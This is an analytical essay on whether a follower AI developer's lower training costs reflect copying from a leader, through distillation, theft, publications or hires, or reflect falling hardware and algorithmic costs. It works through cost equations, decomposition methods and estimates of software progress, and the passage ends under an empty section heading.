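# How much of an AI follower's cheaper catch-up is copying, and how much is falling costs

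## Why does a follower's lower cost not show that it copied?

The first developer to reach a given level of AI capability is the leader, and one that reaches it later is a follower. Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, is expensive for the leader, but a follower a year or two behind usually pays much less. Part of that saving may come from leakage, meaning knowledge, model outputs, weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or know-how that reached the follower from the leader, lawfully or not. Another part comes from chips getting cheaper and training methods improving in the meantime, which would have lowered any newcomer's costs.

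We would expect a follower to spend less whether it copied or benefited from falling costs, so a lower cost alone is little evidence of copying. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes a recent dispute in which Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. The news site Quartz observed that the accusers had not released evidence of how much of China's recent progress comes from that practice and how much from independent work.

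### What a frontier model costs

Training a language model means adjusting its weights repeatedly until it predicts text well. This takes many simple arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total number is the model's training compute. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the training run for a recent frontier model at about 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, they would need about 400 million years to finish.

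Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn FLOP into dollars like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. For Nvidia's H800 chip, rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, they assume 15–35% utilization in the main part of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 30% and $2, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours and costs about $187 million. Across their ranges, the same run could cost from $120 million to $560 million, so converting computation to dollars can by itself change an estimate more than fourfold.

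Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million. It got the same figure from rental prices as from chip depreciation plus electricity. This agreement gives the estimate only limited support, because both calculations use the same guess at chip-hours, which is based on vague public statements by xAI.

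Which costs are counted matters even more. The final training run, which produces the released model, follows a long series of experiments, failed ideas and unreleased models. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Comparing all of OpenAI's research and development compute spending with the cost of a follower's final run would therefore show a roughly tenfold gap even if the two companies' final runs cost the same.

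Company totals are broader still because they include the cost of running models for customers, so they are a poor guide to what any one model cost. Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing dataset sizes, parameter counts and training times for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so the leader's cost in these comparisons is usually an outsider's estimate.

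### Why the bill falls for everyone

Hardware price-performance is how much computation a dollar buys. According to figures collected in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), it doubled roughly every two years for AI chips between 2006 and 2021, which is a factor of about 1.4 a year.

Software progress, which many papers call algorithmic progress, means better algorithms and data that cut the training compute needed for a given capability. If new methods make training three times as efficient, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP now matches one that used 3 × 10²⁵ before, and researchers call the larger number effective compute. Some of these improvements stay inside one company. Those available to all developers at a given date are shared progress. Shared progress and cheaper hardware together make up the cost trend, the yearly fall in the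 price of a fixed capability.

In Pilz and colleagues' account, training turns money into computing operations, at a rate that depends on the hardware, and operations into performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms. Improving either one has an "access effect", which lowers the cost of a given performance, and a "performance effect", which raises the performance a given sum can buy. The cost of training a frontier model can therefore rise, by 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, while the cost of matching an earlier one falls. A leader that spends more on each new model and a follower that pays less to match the last one both benefit from the same improvements.

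The cost of reaching a given level of performance can fall very far. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. The leading company's final training runs can also get smaller. OpenAI needed no rival's secrets to train GPT-5 with less compute than its earlier GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more compute in total, including experiments.

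### How knowledge gets from leader to follower

The channels differ a good deal in what they carry and in whether anyone can close them:

- Papers: the leader publishes a method, or enough about it for others to reconstruct the rest.
- Open weights: the leader releases the trained model itself, and others build on it without paying for the training.
- Model outputs: the follower trains its own model on the leader's answers, a practice known as distillation.
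- Staff moves: researchers take know-how to a new employer, and some of it travels as gossip without anyone moving.
- Theft: someone steals weights, code or documents.
- The bare news that something works: rivals stop wondering whether an idea is feasible and put their effort into it.

Developers may also find something easier to build once they know it can be done. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the idea that runners found it easier to run a mile in under four minutes once one of them had managed it. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. It is hard to tell how much they imitated OpenAI's method and how much they were encouraged by its success.

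Leakage of know-how should save a follower mainly on experiments, since it can skip the ideas that failed. Denain and Wu point out that followers should then put a larger share of their research compute into final runs than leaders do. MiniMax, which Anthropic says drew over 13 million exchanges from Claude, fits this pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive because it covers three companies and has wide error bars. Know-how also flows from followers to leaders, since leading companies read the followers' papers and hire their researchers.

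### Splitting the saving

The two causes can go into one equation:

follower's cost = leader's cost × (1 − λ) ÷ (h × a)^t

Here h is the yearly factor for hardware price-performance, a is the yearly factor for shared software progress, and t is the number of years between the two models. Dividing the leader's cost by (h × a)^t gives what the trend alone would have the follower pay. The remaining term, λ (lambda), is the imitation advantage: the fraction of that trend price which the follower avoids thanks to leakage. Turned around, the equation reads

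λ = 1 − (follower's cost ÷ leader's cost) × (h × a)^t

Suppose the leader pays $100 million and the follower pays $10 million for the same capability one year later. Ignoring the trend means setting h and a to 1, which gives a λ of 90%. If h is 1.4 and a is 3, the trend price is $100 million ÷ 4.2, or $23.8 million, and λ falls to 58%. If a is 10 instead, the trend price is $7.1 million. The follower paid more than that, so the trend alone can account for its lower cost, without any leakage.

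| Yearly software factor a (h = 1.4) | Trend price after one year | λ if the follower pays $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| No trend at all (a = h = 1) | $100 million | 90% |
| 2 | $35.7 million | 72% |
| 3 | $23.8 million | 58% |
| 5 | $14.3 million | 30% |
| 10 | $7.1 million | below zero |

Both 3 and 10 are serious values for *a*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3, so a run that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. An Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, though its author says the guess might change from day to day. The hardware factor is much less contentious, and using Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49 would move the 58% only to 55%. The conclusion about our imaginary follower therefore depends on *a*, and the break-even value, about 7, is well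 within the range that informed people consider plausible.

The 58% is a share of the trend price, not the share of the $90 million saving that copying explains. Because the two causes multiply, the split in dollars depends on which one is taken out first. Taking out the trend first attributes $76.2 million of the saving to the trend and $13.8 million to leakage. Taking out leakage first attributes $58 million to leakage and $32 million to the trend. A logarithmic split is the same in either order. The follower's tenfold advantage is 4.2 (trend) times about 2.4 (leakage), which makes leakage 38% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

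The dates matter nearly as much as a, because t is an exponent. If the leader finished training six months before it released its model, and the follower released its own as soon as training ended, the true gap is a year and a half, the trend price is $11.6 million, and λ falls from 58% to 14%.

The comparison also has to be between equally capable models. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold by imitating AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, from little more than high-level facts about its design. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute. But it scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, so some of the apparent saving came from training a weaker model.

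Even if every input is right, the arithmetic gives only a residual, the part of the saving left after removing the cost trend. It equals the imitation advantage only if the follower is otherwise an average developer buying average chips, and developers vary widely. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models and found that, among smaller models, some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Within a single company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A residual of 2.4 is small compared with that variation, so it could come from copying, a talented team, or a model that happened to turn out well. Conversely, a follower whose λ is below zero may have copied a great deal and lost the benefit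 through poor chips or clumsy engineering.

A method that a leader publishes could count toward either λ or a. The paper leaks the method to the follower, and soon afterwards every developer knows it. Any estimate of a that draws on models from across the field will already include the method's effect, so adding it to λ as well would count it twice.

### Why the size of λ matters

Governments and companies that want to keep a lead can affect different terms of the cost equation. Secrecy, computer security and limits on who may use a model affect λ. Export controls on chips can lower the follower's h by leaving it with more expensive or worse hardware. They can also cap how much computation the follower can get at any price, which the equation doesn't include.

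In the example with a = 3, perfect secrecy would raise the follower's bill from $10 million to $23.8 million, and falling costs would bring it back to $10 million in about seven months. With a = 10, nothing leaks, so secrecy would leave the bill at $10 million. A measure that halved the computation the follower gets per dollar would double its bill to $20 million in both cases.

Compute may be the tighter constraint at the very top. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Epoch AI's author doubts that imitation makes up for a gap of that size, but allows that training on a leader's outputs may narrow it several-fold. Secrecy might also have a larger effect than the equation suggests, because leaders that stop publishing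 slow shared progress for other leaders as well as for followers. Still, anyone who enters the full 90% as leakage in a race model, a mathematical model of rivals competing to reach an advanced AI capability first, will overestimate how much secrecy holds back a follower, because the trend would have carried the follower most of the way anyway.

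## What would the follower have paid without the leader?

To work out how much leakage saved a follower, we have to compare what it paid with what it would have paid without leakage. We can't observe the second amount because it belongs to a counterfactual, a world that differs from the real one in a chosen respect. "Without leakage" could also mean several different worlds. The follower might have had no stolen files, no access to the leader's model, or no papers to read, and it would have paid a different amount in each case. The imitation advantage λ has a separate value for each, so two researchers can report very different values without either having made a mistake.

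### Five worlds without leakage

| World | What the follower loses | What it still has |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | Stolen weights, code and documents | The leader's papers and outputs, lawful hires, the news that the capability exists |
| No use of the leader's outputs | Training examples from a stronger model | Papers, hires, the news |
| No publication by the leader | Methods and weights that the leader released | Outputs, hires, everyone else's research, the news |
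| No news that the capability is possible | The assurance that the effort can succeed, plus any outputs or papers that would give the secret away | Earlier research |
| No leader at all | All of the above, and the leader's effect on chips, investment and the supply of trained researchers | Whatever the rest of the field would have developed |

Stolen weights would save a follower almost all the cost of developing a model, including the final training run and the research before it. Stolen code or experiment records would save research costs but not the cost of the run. Without the leader's outputs, a follower has to pay people to write training examples or generate them with its own weaker model. If it also lacks the leader's publications, it has to rediscover the methods or wait for somebody else to publish them.

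Without the leader, costs might also have fallen more slowly. Epoch AI credits OpenAI with launching the boom in AI computing, so without OpenAI, chipmakers might have had less reason to improve their products quickly. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, because OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, but some of the other buyers may have been following its example.

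The savings in these worlds don't add up to the saving from all leakage together. Suppose a method reaches the follower through both a paper and a researcher it hires from the leader. The follower loses the method only if both channels are removed, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that leakage was worthless. Adding up the separate effects can also overstate the total. If the leader's outputs are useful only to a team that has also learned how to train on them, removing either one eliminates the same saving, so the sum counts it twice.

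To estimate what better protection of weights would achieve, a researcher should assume that the follower still has access to the leader's papers, hires and public model. In the earlier example, the leader spends $100 million and the follower spends $10 million a year later, with software progress of 3 a year. The trend price stays at $23.8 million, and theft can account for at most 58% of it. To estimate the effect of openness, the researcher has to assume that nobody had the leader's papers, which slows the trend. If software progress would then have been 2 a year, the trend price rises to $35.7 million and λ to 72%, although what each company spent is unchanged.

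Followers' past training bills are a poor guide to the value of weight security, because a follower that paid for a full training run evidently didn't just copy the leader's weights. The theft that security teams worry about most would give a follower the leader's capability for almost no training cost.

Openness also changes how much research labs do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race and considers a policy under which every lab publishes its findings immediately. All the labs then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and the private reason to hurry disappears. In an example with three labs, research input falls to 0.06%, compared with 0.33% when the model removes only the contest. Those percentages depend on the model's assumptions, and no real lab publishes everything immediately. Still, a comparison of an open world with a closed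 one probably misses part of the effect if it holds research spending fixed.

### Research that the leader did not do

Open research is a hard case because much of it doesn't come from the leader. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 methods used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 methods listed for its model. Of the other 12, three came from universities, three from companies in China, Britain and Singapore, and six from companies based at least partly in the United States. Even if we treat all the American companies as a single leader and suppose they had published none of their research, only about a third of the 17 methods would be missing.

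DeepSeek's own share is probably smaller than five in 17, since developers tend to cite their own work. The list covers only published methods for pretraining, the long first phase of training, so it leaves out any know-how that reached DeepSeek in other ways.

A count of methods also treats them as equally valuable, which they aren't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The other was Chinchilla, a rule for balancing model size against training data, which Google's DeepMind published in 2022. If Google had kept both to itself, a follower today might pay more than the leader did. Comparing the leader's costs with the follower's a year later can't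 show how much the follower gained from Google's publications, because the leader uses the Transformer too.

Other people would probably have found many of these methods eventually. Barnett estimates that researchers limited to the computation that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could still have developed about half of the 36 methods. The saving from a published method therefore lasts only until someone else would have published it.

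For cost comparisons, it seems best to count everything published as part of the trend, whoever published it, and then to ask separately how much slower the trend would have been if the leader had published nothing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up, assumes that all developers share hardware and software gains. It calls this a simplification and acknowledges that progress for small developers could slow substantially if leading companies kept their innovations to themselves.

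### Chips and salaries

Smuggled and rented chips are help from abroad, but a follower doesn't learn from them how the leader built its model. Epoch AI expects that Chinese developers could keep adding compute by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud. A company that rents Nvidia chips in another country benefits from the same hardware trend as any other customer. To estimate the value of this access, we need another counterfactual, in which export controls work perfectly but knowledge still leaks from the leader.

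Smuggling can make leakage look smaller than it is, because smugglers' markups raise the follower's bill. Suppose the whole $10 million in our example went on chips, and smugglers charged 50% above the market price. The run would have cost $6.7 million at market prices, which raises λ from 58% to 72%. A government subsidy has the opposite effect, since it lowers the follower's bill and the saving looks like the result of copying. Comparing training compute instead of dollars avoids both problems.

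Salaries cause similar confusion when a comparison includes staff costs. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. DeepSeek would probably have kept most of that saving even if nothing had leaked to it.

### Which costs leakage removes

Know-how saves a follower mainly on failed experiments, so comparing final runs misses that saving. The omission could be large, because final runs made up only about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that total from press reports on documents OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, where the $1 billion was one year's share of a bill spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research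 spending in 2024 at $2 billion. The documents date from September, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The cost of final runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Even the highest values together give $1.2 billion, so final runs were very likely the smaller part of the total.

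Followers also spend most of their research compute on work other than final runs. The figures that Denain and Wu collected imply that MiniMax spent about $109 million of its $141 million this way, and that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) spent about $189 million of its $216 million.

Including OpenAI's research spending raises the estimate of λ, because it suggests how much a follower could save. Including the followers' own research spending lowers the estimate, because they still had to spend that money. Part of OpenAI's spending also went to unreleased models and general research, so attributing all of it to the released models makes λ too high. Experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs and idle periods, so they count for less in a comparison of operations than in one of dollars.

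If experiments get cheaper at the same rate as final runs, we can connect the λ for final runs with the λ for all research compute:

1 − λ(total) = (1 − λ(final)) × (leader's final-run share ÷ follower's final-run share)

If a follower's final run cost exactly the trend price, λ(final) is zero. But if the leader put 9.6% of its research compute spending into final runs, as OpenAI did, λ(total) is 58% for a follower that put in 22.6% of its own, as MiniMax did, and 22% for one that put in 12.3%, as Z.ai did.

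The difference between those two results may come from a single product, the video model Hailuo 02, which took about 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share is 12.2%, and λ(total) falls to 21%. Denain and Wu treat 12.2% as a lower bound because they could remove Hailuo's training runs but not the experiments behind them. Their 90% interval for the share is 6.4% to 23.5%, which puts λ(total) anywhere from below zero to 59%. The shares also don't show that leakage is the cause, since a follower may run fewer experiments because it has less money or isn't trying to do anything new.

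We can't tell from published papers what the skipped experiments would have cost. For the 12 methods that DeepSeek took from others, the experiments in Barnett's catalog add up to about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly $1 million at $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilization. Barnett could count only the experiments that researchers reported when they introduced a method, so his figures leave out failures, early exploration and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. Skipping only the cataloged experiments would have saved DeepSeek very little, but know-how from a leader should also save a follower the cost of this uncounted work.

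### What the news alone is worth

Sometimes a follower learns little more than that something can be done, but even that could save it money. Suppose research projects cost $50 million each and one in five succeeds. On average, a leader pays $250 million for each success. A follower that hears which project worked can start there and pay $50 million, without knowing anything about the leader's method. The leader also spent $50 million on the successful project, so comparing only the two projects would miss the $200 million the leader spent on projects the follower never had to try.

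The example assumes that anyone who picks the right project will finish it. If several approaches might work, the follower still has to pay for some that fail.

Epoch AI repeats a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1. That is very little time for a new line of research, so if the report is right, Anthropic probably already had most of what it needed. It may have learned from the announcement mainly where to focus its effort. Or it may have been about to build a reasoning model anyway, in which case the news saved it little or no work. We would need to know what Anthropic was planning before the announcement to tell which is true.

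News can't save a follower the time that training takes. Even a company that knew exactly how to reproduce a new model might need about three months to train it, and the leader would move further ahead in that time. News is also the only kind of leakage that a leader can't prevent while selling the product, so an estimate of what better security could achieve should leave it out.

### Dividing a saving that has two causes

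Suppose the trend cuts costs tenfold and leakage cuts them twofold, so that they fall from $100 million to $5 million. Leakage's share of the $95 million saving again depends on which cut we apply first. If we apply leakage first, it cuts costs from $100 million to $50 million and explains 53% of the saving. If we apply the trend first, leakage only cuts costs from $10 million to $5 million and explains 5%.

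Economists often handle this with the Shapley value, which averages a cause's contribution over every possible order. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that only this method combines: the contributions add up to the whole, the order makes no difference, a cause with no effect gets nothing, and contributions scale with the outcome. With two causes there are two orders, so leakage gets the average of $50 million and $5 million.

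On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, leakage's share is log 2 ÷ log 20, or 23%.

| Method | Saving due to leakage | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage first | $50 million | 53% |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley) | $27.5 million | 29% |
| Logarithms | no dollar figure | 23% |
| Leakage last | $5 million | 5% |

The Shapley share depends on how finely we list the causes. If we split the tenfold trend into a twofold gain from hardware and a fivefold gain from software, leakage's share drops from 29% to 25%, although nothing about the follower has changed. Audoly and colleagues describe a version that treats related causes as a group, which restores the 29%, but someone has to choose the groups. The logarithmic share is 23% whether or not we split the trend.

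Another, more general argument for logarithms comes from *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* (Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia, 1980), which showed that the logarithmic change is the only measure of relative change that is symmetric, additive and normed. This means that a halving and a doubling have the same size with opposite signs, successive changes add up to the total change, and small changes are close to ordinary percentages.

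The choice of method already affects how much algorithms seem to matter in accounts of AI progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that training compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, and that better algorithms were equivalent to a further 22,000-fold increase. On a log scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth. The paper also uses a Shapley analysis to explain why GPT-3 predicts text better than a 2012 network, and attributes 81% of that improvement to larger models and datasets. The two figures don't conflict, because they cover different periods and measure different outcomes.

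Researchers should report the two factors, tenfold and twofold, because they don't depend on the order chosen and anyone can calculate the other figures from them. If they need a single percentage, the logarithmic share is the safest. For a decision about secrecy, the useful dollar figure is the $5 million saving found by applying leakage last. Costs have already fallen, and without leakage the follower would have paid $10 million instead of $5 million, which is a λ of 50%. Applying leakage first assumes that chips and methods never improved, which no secrecy policy could bring about.

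Leakage's logarithmic share shrinks as costs keep falling. If costs fall another tenfold, its share drops from 23% to 13%, even though leakage still halves the follower's bill. Logarithmic shares also suit only causes whose effects multiply. Savings on experiments and on the final run add together, so researchers should work out the factors separately for each.

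## How fast does the cost of a given capability fall for everyone?

Researchers know the hardware factor, h, much more precisely than the software factor, a, because chips have prices and published speeds. To estimate the software factor, they have to compare models of different ability, often guessing how much compute went into each.

### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter from early 2023 to late 2025, it divided the total rated performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid, in constant dollars, then fitted an exponential trend to the 12 results. The data cover 24 kinds of chip, weighted by sales. Performance per dollar in the last quarter was about 2.5 times that in the first, which implies growth of only 40% a year, so the estimate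 depends somewhat on how the growth rate is calculated.

Performance per dollar also grew unevenly, rising by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as Nvidia's new Blackwell chips took over the market. In our example of the $10 million follower, if a is 3, λ is 68% in a slow year for hardware, 55% at the average rate and 40% in a fast year. Developers train on a mixture of old and new chips, which smooths out the jumps, so the average is usually the safer choice when we don't know which chips a follower used.

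Some followers can't get the average performance per dollar. Nvidia designed the H20 for China under American export rules. In early 2025, a dollar spent on it bought about a third as much rated performance as a dollar spent on the older H100, and less than a fifth as much as a dollar spent on the Blackwell-generation GB200. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out memory speed and because prices in restricted markets are especially uncertain. Still, for a developer confined to H20s, the same performance got more expensive while it was getting cheaper for everyone else. The figures for Google's and Amazon's own chips probably understate what an outside customer would pay, because they use what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners.

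### The least compute for a fixed score

The more direct way to estimate software progress is to watch how little training compute developers need to reach a fixed level of capability. It works like this:

1. Choose a narrow band of capability and find the first model that reached it.
2. Go through the later models in the same band, keeping each one that used less training compute than any before it.
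3. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date and fit a straight line.

If the line falls from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, a is 10. Researchers repeat this for several bands and usually report the median.

They need a measure of capability that works for both old and new models, and most benchmarks don't. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong ones all score near 100% on an easy test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. They assumed that

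score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 published scores. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

Ho and colleagues fitted lines in ten overlapping bands of this scale and got yearly factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. They consider the method unreliable because each line rests on so few models. It can go badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a month of software progress gives a yearly factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

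Epoch AI also lists an estimate by Aaron Scher, who applied the method to models released from 2023 to 2025. The median was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the better-documented bands was close to 60×. One band produced a factor of 30,000. Scher's overall guess, which takes other research into account, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

There are reasons to think these lines are too steep. If the first model in a band used more compute than it needed, the line starts too high. xAI's Grok 3 was the first in its band, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band about a week later with far less estimated compute. OpenAI's o1 might have given that line a lower starting point, but it's missing from the data because there was no good estimate of its compute. At the other end of the line, the method keeps the models with the least compute, so a single model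 whose compute was underestimated can set the slope for the whole band.

Wasteful models explain only part of the result, however. Removing Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which also has a reputation for using a lot of compute, lowers the weighted average only from 57× to 44× and leaves the median at 16×. Several bands that contain neither model also give factors between 16× and 26×.

A more serious problem is that benchmark scores may overstate recent models' abilities. Developers increasingly train for the popular benchmarks, and test questions end up in training data. Recent models also reason at length before they answer, which raises their scores without raising the cost of training, but moves part of the total cost to use. Whether that counts as a saving depends on what the model is for. Someone who wants to perform a dangerous task once may not care about a few extra dollars, but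 a company serving millions of customers will.

Results from this method range from nearly nothing to 30,000×, which is reason to doubt any exact figure it gives. The spread is weaker evidence against fast progress in general, since most of the bands give factors well above 3.

A comparison at equal compute gives a lower number. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used the way scores rise with compute among OpenAI's other models to calculate that software progress between the two was about 2× to 5× a year.

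### Fitting capability to compute and date

The alternative is to write down an equation for how capability depends on compute and software, then fit it to many models at once. For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues used

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises when a developer uses more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they needed models that differ in compute and little else. They used three generations of Meta's Llama, each with four models of different sizes, and got an average k of 0.168. Knowing k, they could work out b for other models. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore

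a = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This figure depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. The researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. Across the three families, the intervals run from 1× to 50×.

Estimating k from every model with known compute, instead of from the Llama families, lowers a to 2.7. But newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A regression that estimates the effects of compute and release date together gives 20×, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×, but it also has difficulty separating the two. The same dataset can therefore support estimates from about 3× to 20× a year, depending on how the researcher separates the effect of compute from that of better methods.

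The best-known estimate, about 3× a year, comes from an older paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which looked at how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. With updated data, Epoch AI gives the estimate a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. The equation behind it assumes that software improves steadily and that all developers have equally good software on any given date.

Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, objected that developers clearly differ, which could bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation attributes some of the effect of those methods to compute and underestimates software progress. If those developers are wasteful instead, it underestimates the effect of compute and overestimates software progress. Whitfill calculated that true growth could be as low as one-ninth of the original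 estimate. The objection is strong because Mertens and colleagues found enormous differences in efficiency between developers and even within a single company.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, avoided ordinary benchmark scores. They used the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Their equation is

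software growth = (time-horizon growth ÷ e) − compute growth

with all growth rates in natural logarithms. The number e is how much the time horizon grows, in percent, when compute grows by 1% and methods stay the same. From the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they estimated it at about 0.45.

We can roughly reproduce their result. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of 1.19 a year in natural logs. Dividing by e, which is 0.454, gives 2.62. If training compute grew fourfold a year, subtracting 1.39 leaves 1.23, or about 3.4× a year. Their own calculation gives 3.5×, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×. Unlike the older estimate, this one includes post-training, the work developers do after a model has learned to predict text. But e comes from only two model families, and the researchers say they measured the Llama models less carefully than METR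 usually does.

Post-training is probably the biggest gap in the evidence, because developers publish very little about how much compute they use for it. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about 10× more compute on science and math tests, and an informal figure from Anthropic of 3× a year for post-training in general. If that 3× is right and comes on top of 3× a year from pre-training, the total is 9× a year, close to the best guess of 10× we used earlier. That guess comes from an essay by Anson Ho, who also worked on several of the statistical estimates. It is a judgment about all training, and Ho thinks most of the published estimates miss part of the gain.

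| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly factor a | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 (95% interval) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks, 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 2–37 (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 38 benchmarks, Llama families | 6 | 1–50 (across families) |
| Ho and colleagues, fixed capability | Same benchmarks, ten bands | 10 | 2–400 (across bands) |
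| Ho and colleagues, regression | Same benchmarks, compute and date | 20 | 7–40 (95% interval) |
| Scher, as listed by Epoch AI | Fixed scores, 2023–2025, plus judgment | 20 | 2–200 (80% interval) |
| Ho's judgment for Epoch AI | Review of the estimates | 10 | 2–50 (80% interval) |

Several of these estimates use the same compute figures and the same Llama models, so their agreement that progress is "several times a year" is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent studies would be.

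### Catching up and moving ahead

Researchers disagree partly about what to measure. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is how much more the most advanced developers can do with their compute because methods have improved. Frontier progress is harder to observe, because we would need to know how well last year's methods would have worked with this year's much larger compute budgets. Nobody trains a huge model with outdated methods, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models.

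Our cost equation should use the rate of catch-up progress, since that is the progress a follower benefits from. This rate could well be the faster of the two, because followers know the goal is reachable and may train on existing models' outputs. Even people who think Scher's estimate is too high have accepted that 3× is too low for catch-up.

Catch-up rates also depend on which model the follower is matching. A developer matching Grok 4 can immediately save a lot of compute by being as efficient as OpenAI, but one matching OpenAI's own GPT-5 has no such easy saving. A single yearly rate averaged across the two cases would be wrong for both.

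It would be better to treat a leader's waste as a one-off saving. Suppose a leader spent $100 million on a model that an efficient rival could have trained for $50 million at the time. The cost trend should then start from $50 million. With h × a at 4.5, the trend price a year later is $11 million, and a follower that pays $10 million has a λ of 10%. Starting from $100 million would instead give a trend price of $22 million and a λ of 55%. We rarely know what an efficient rival would have paid, but the cost of a similar model released within a few weeks gives some idea.

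### Gains that appear only at large scale

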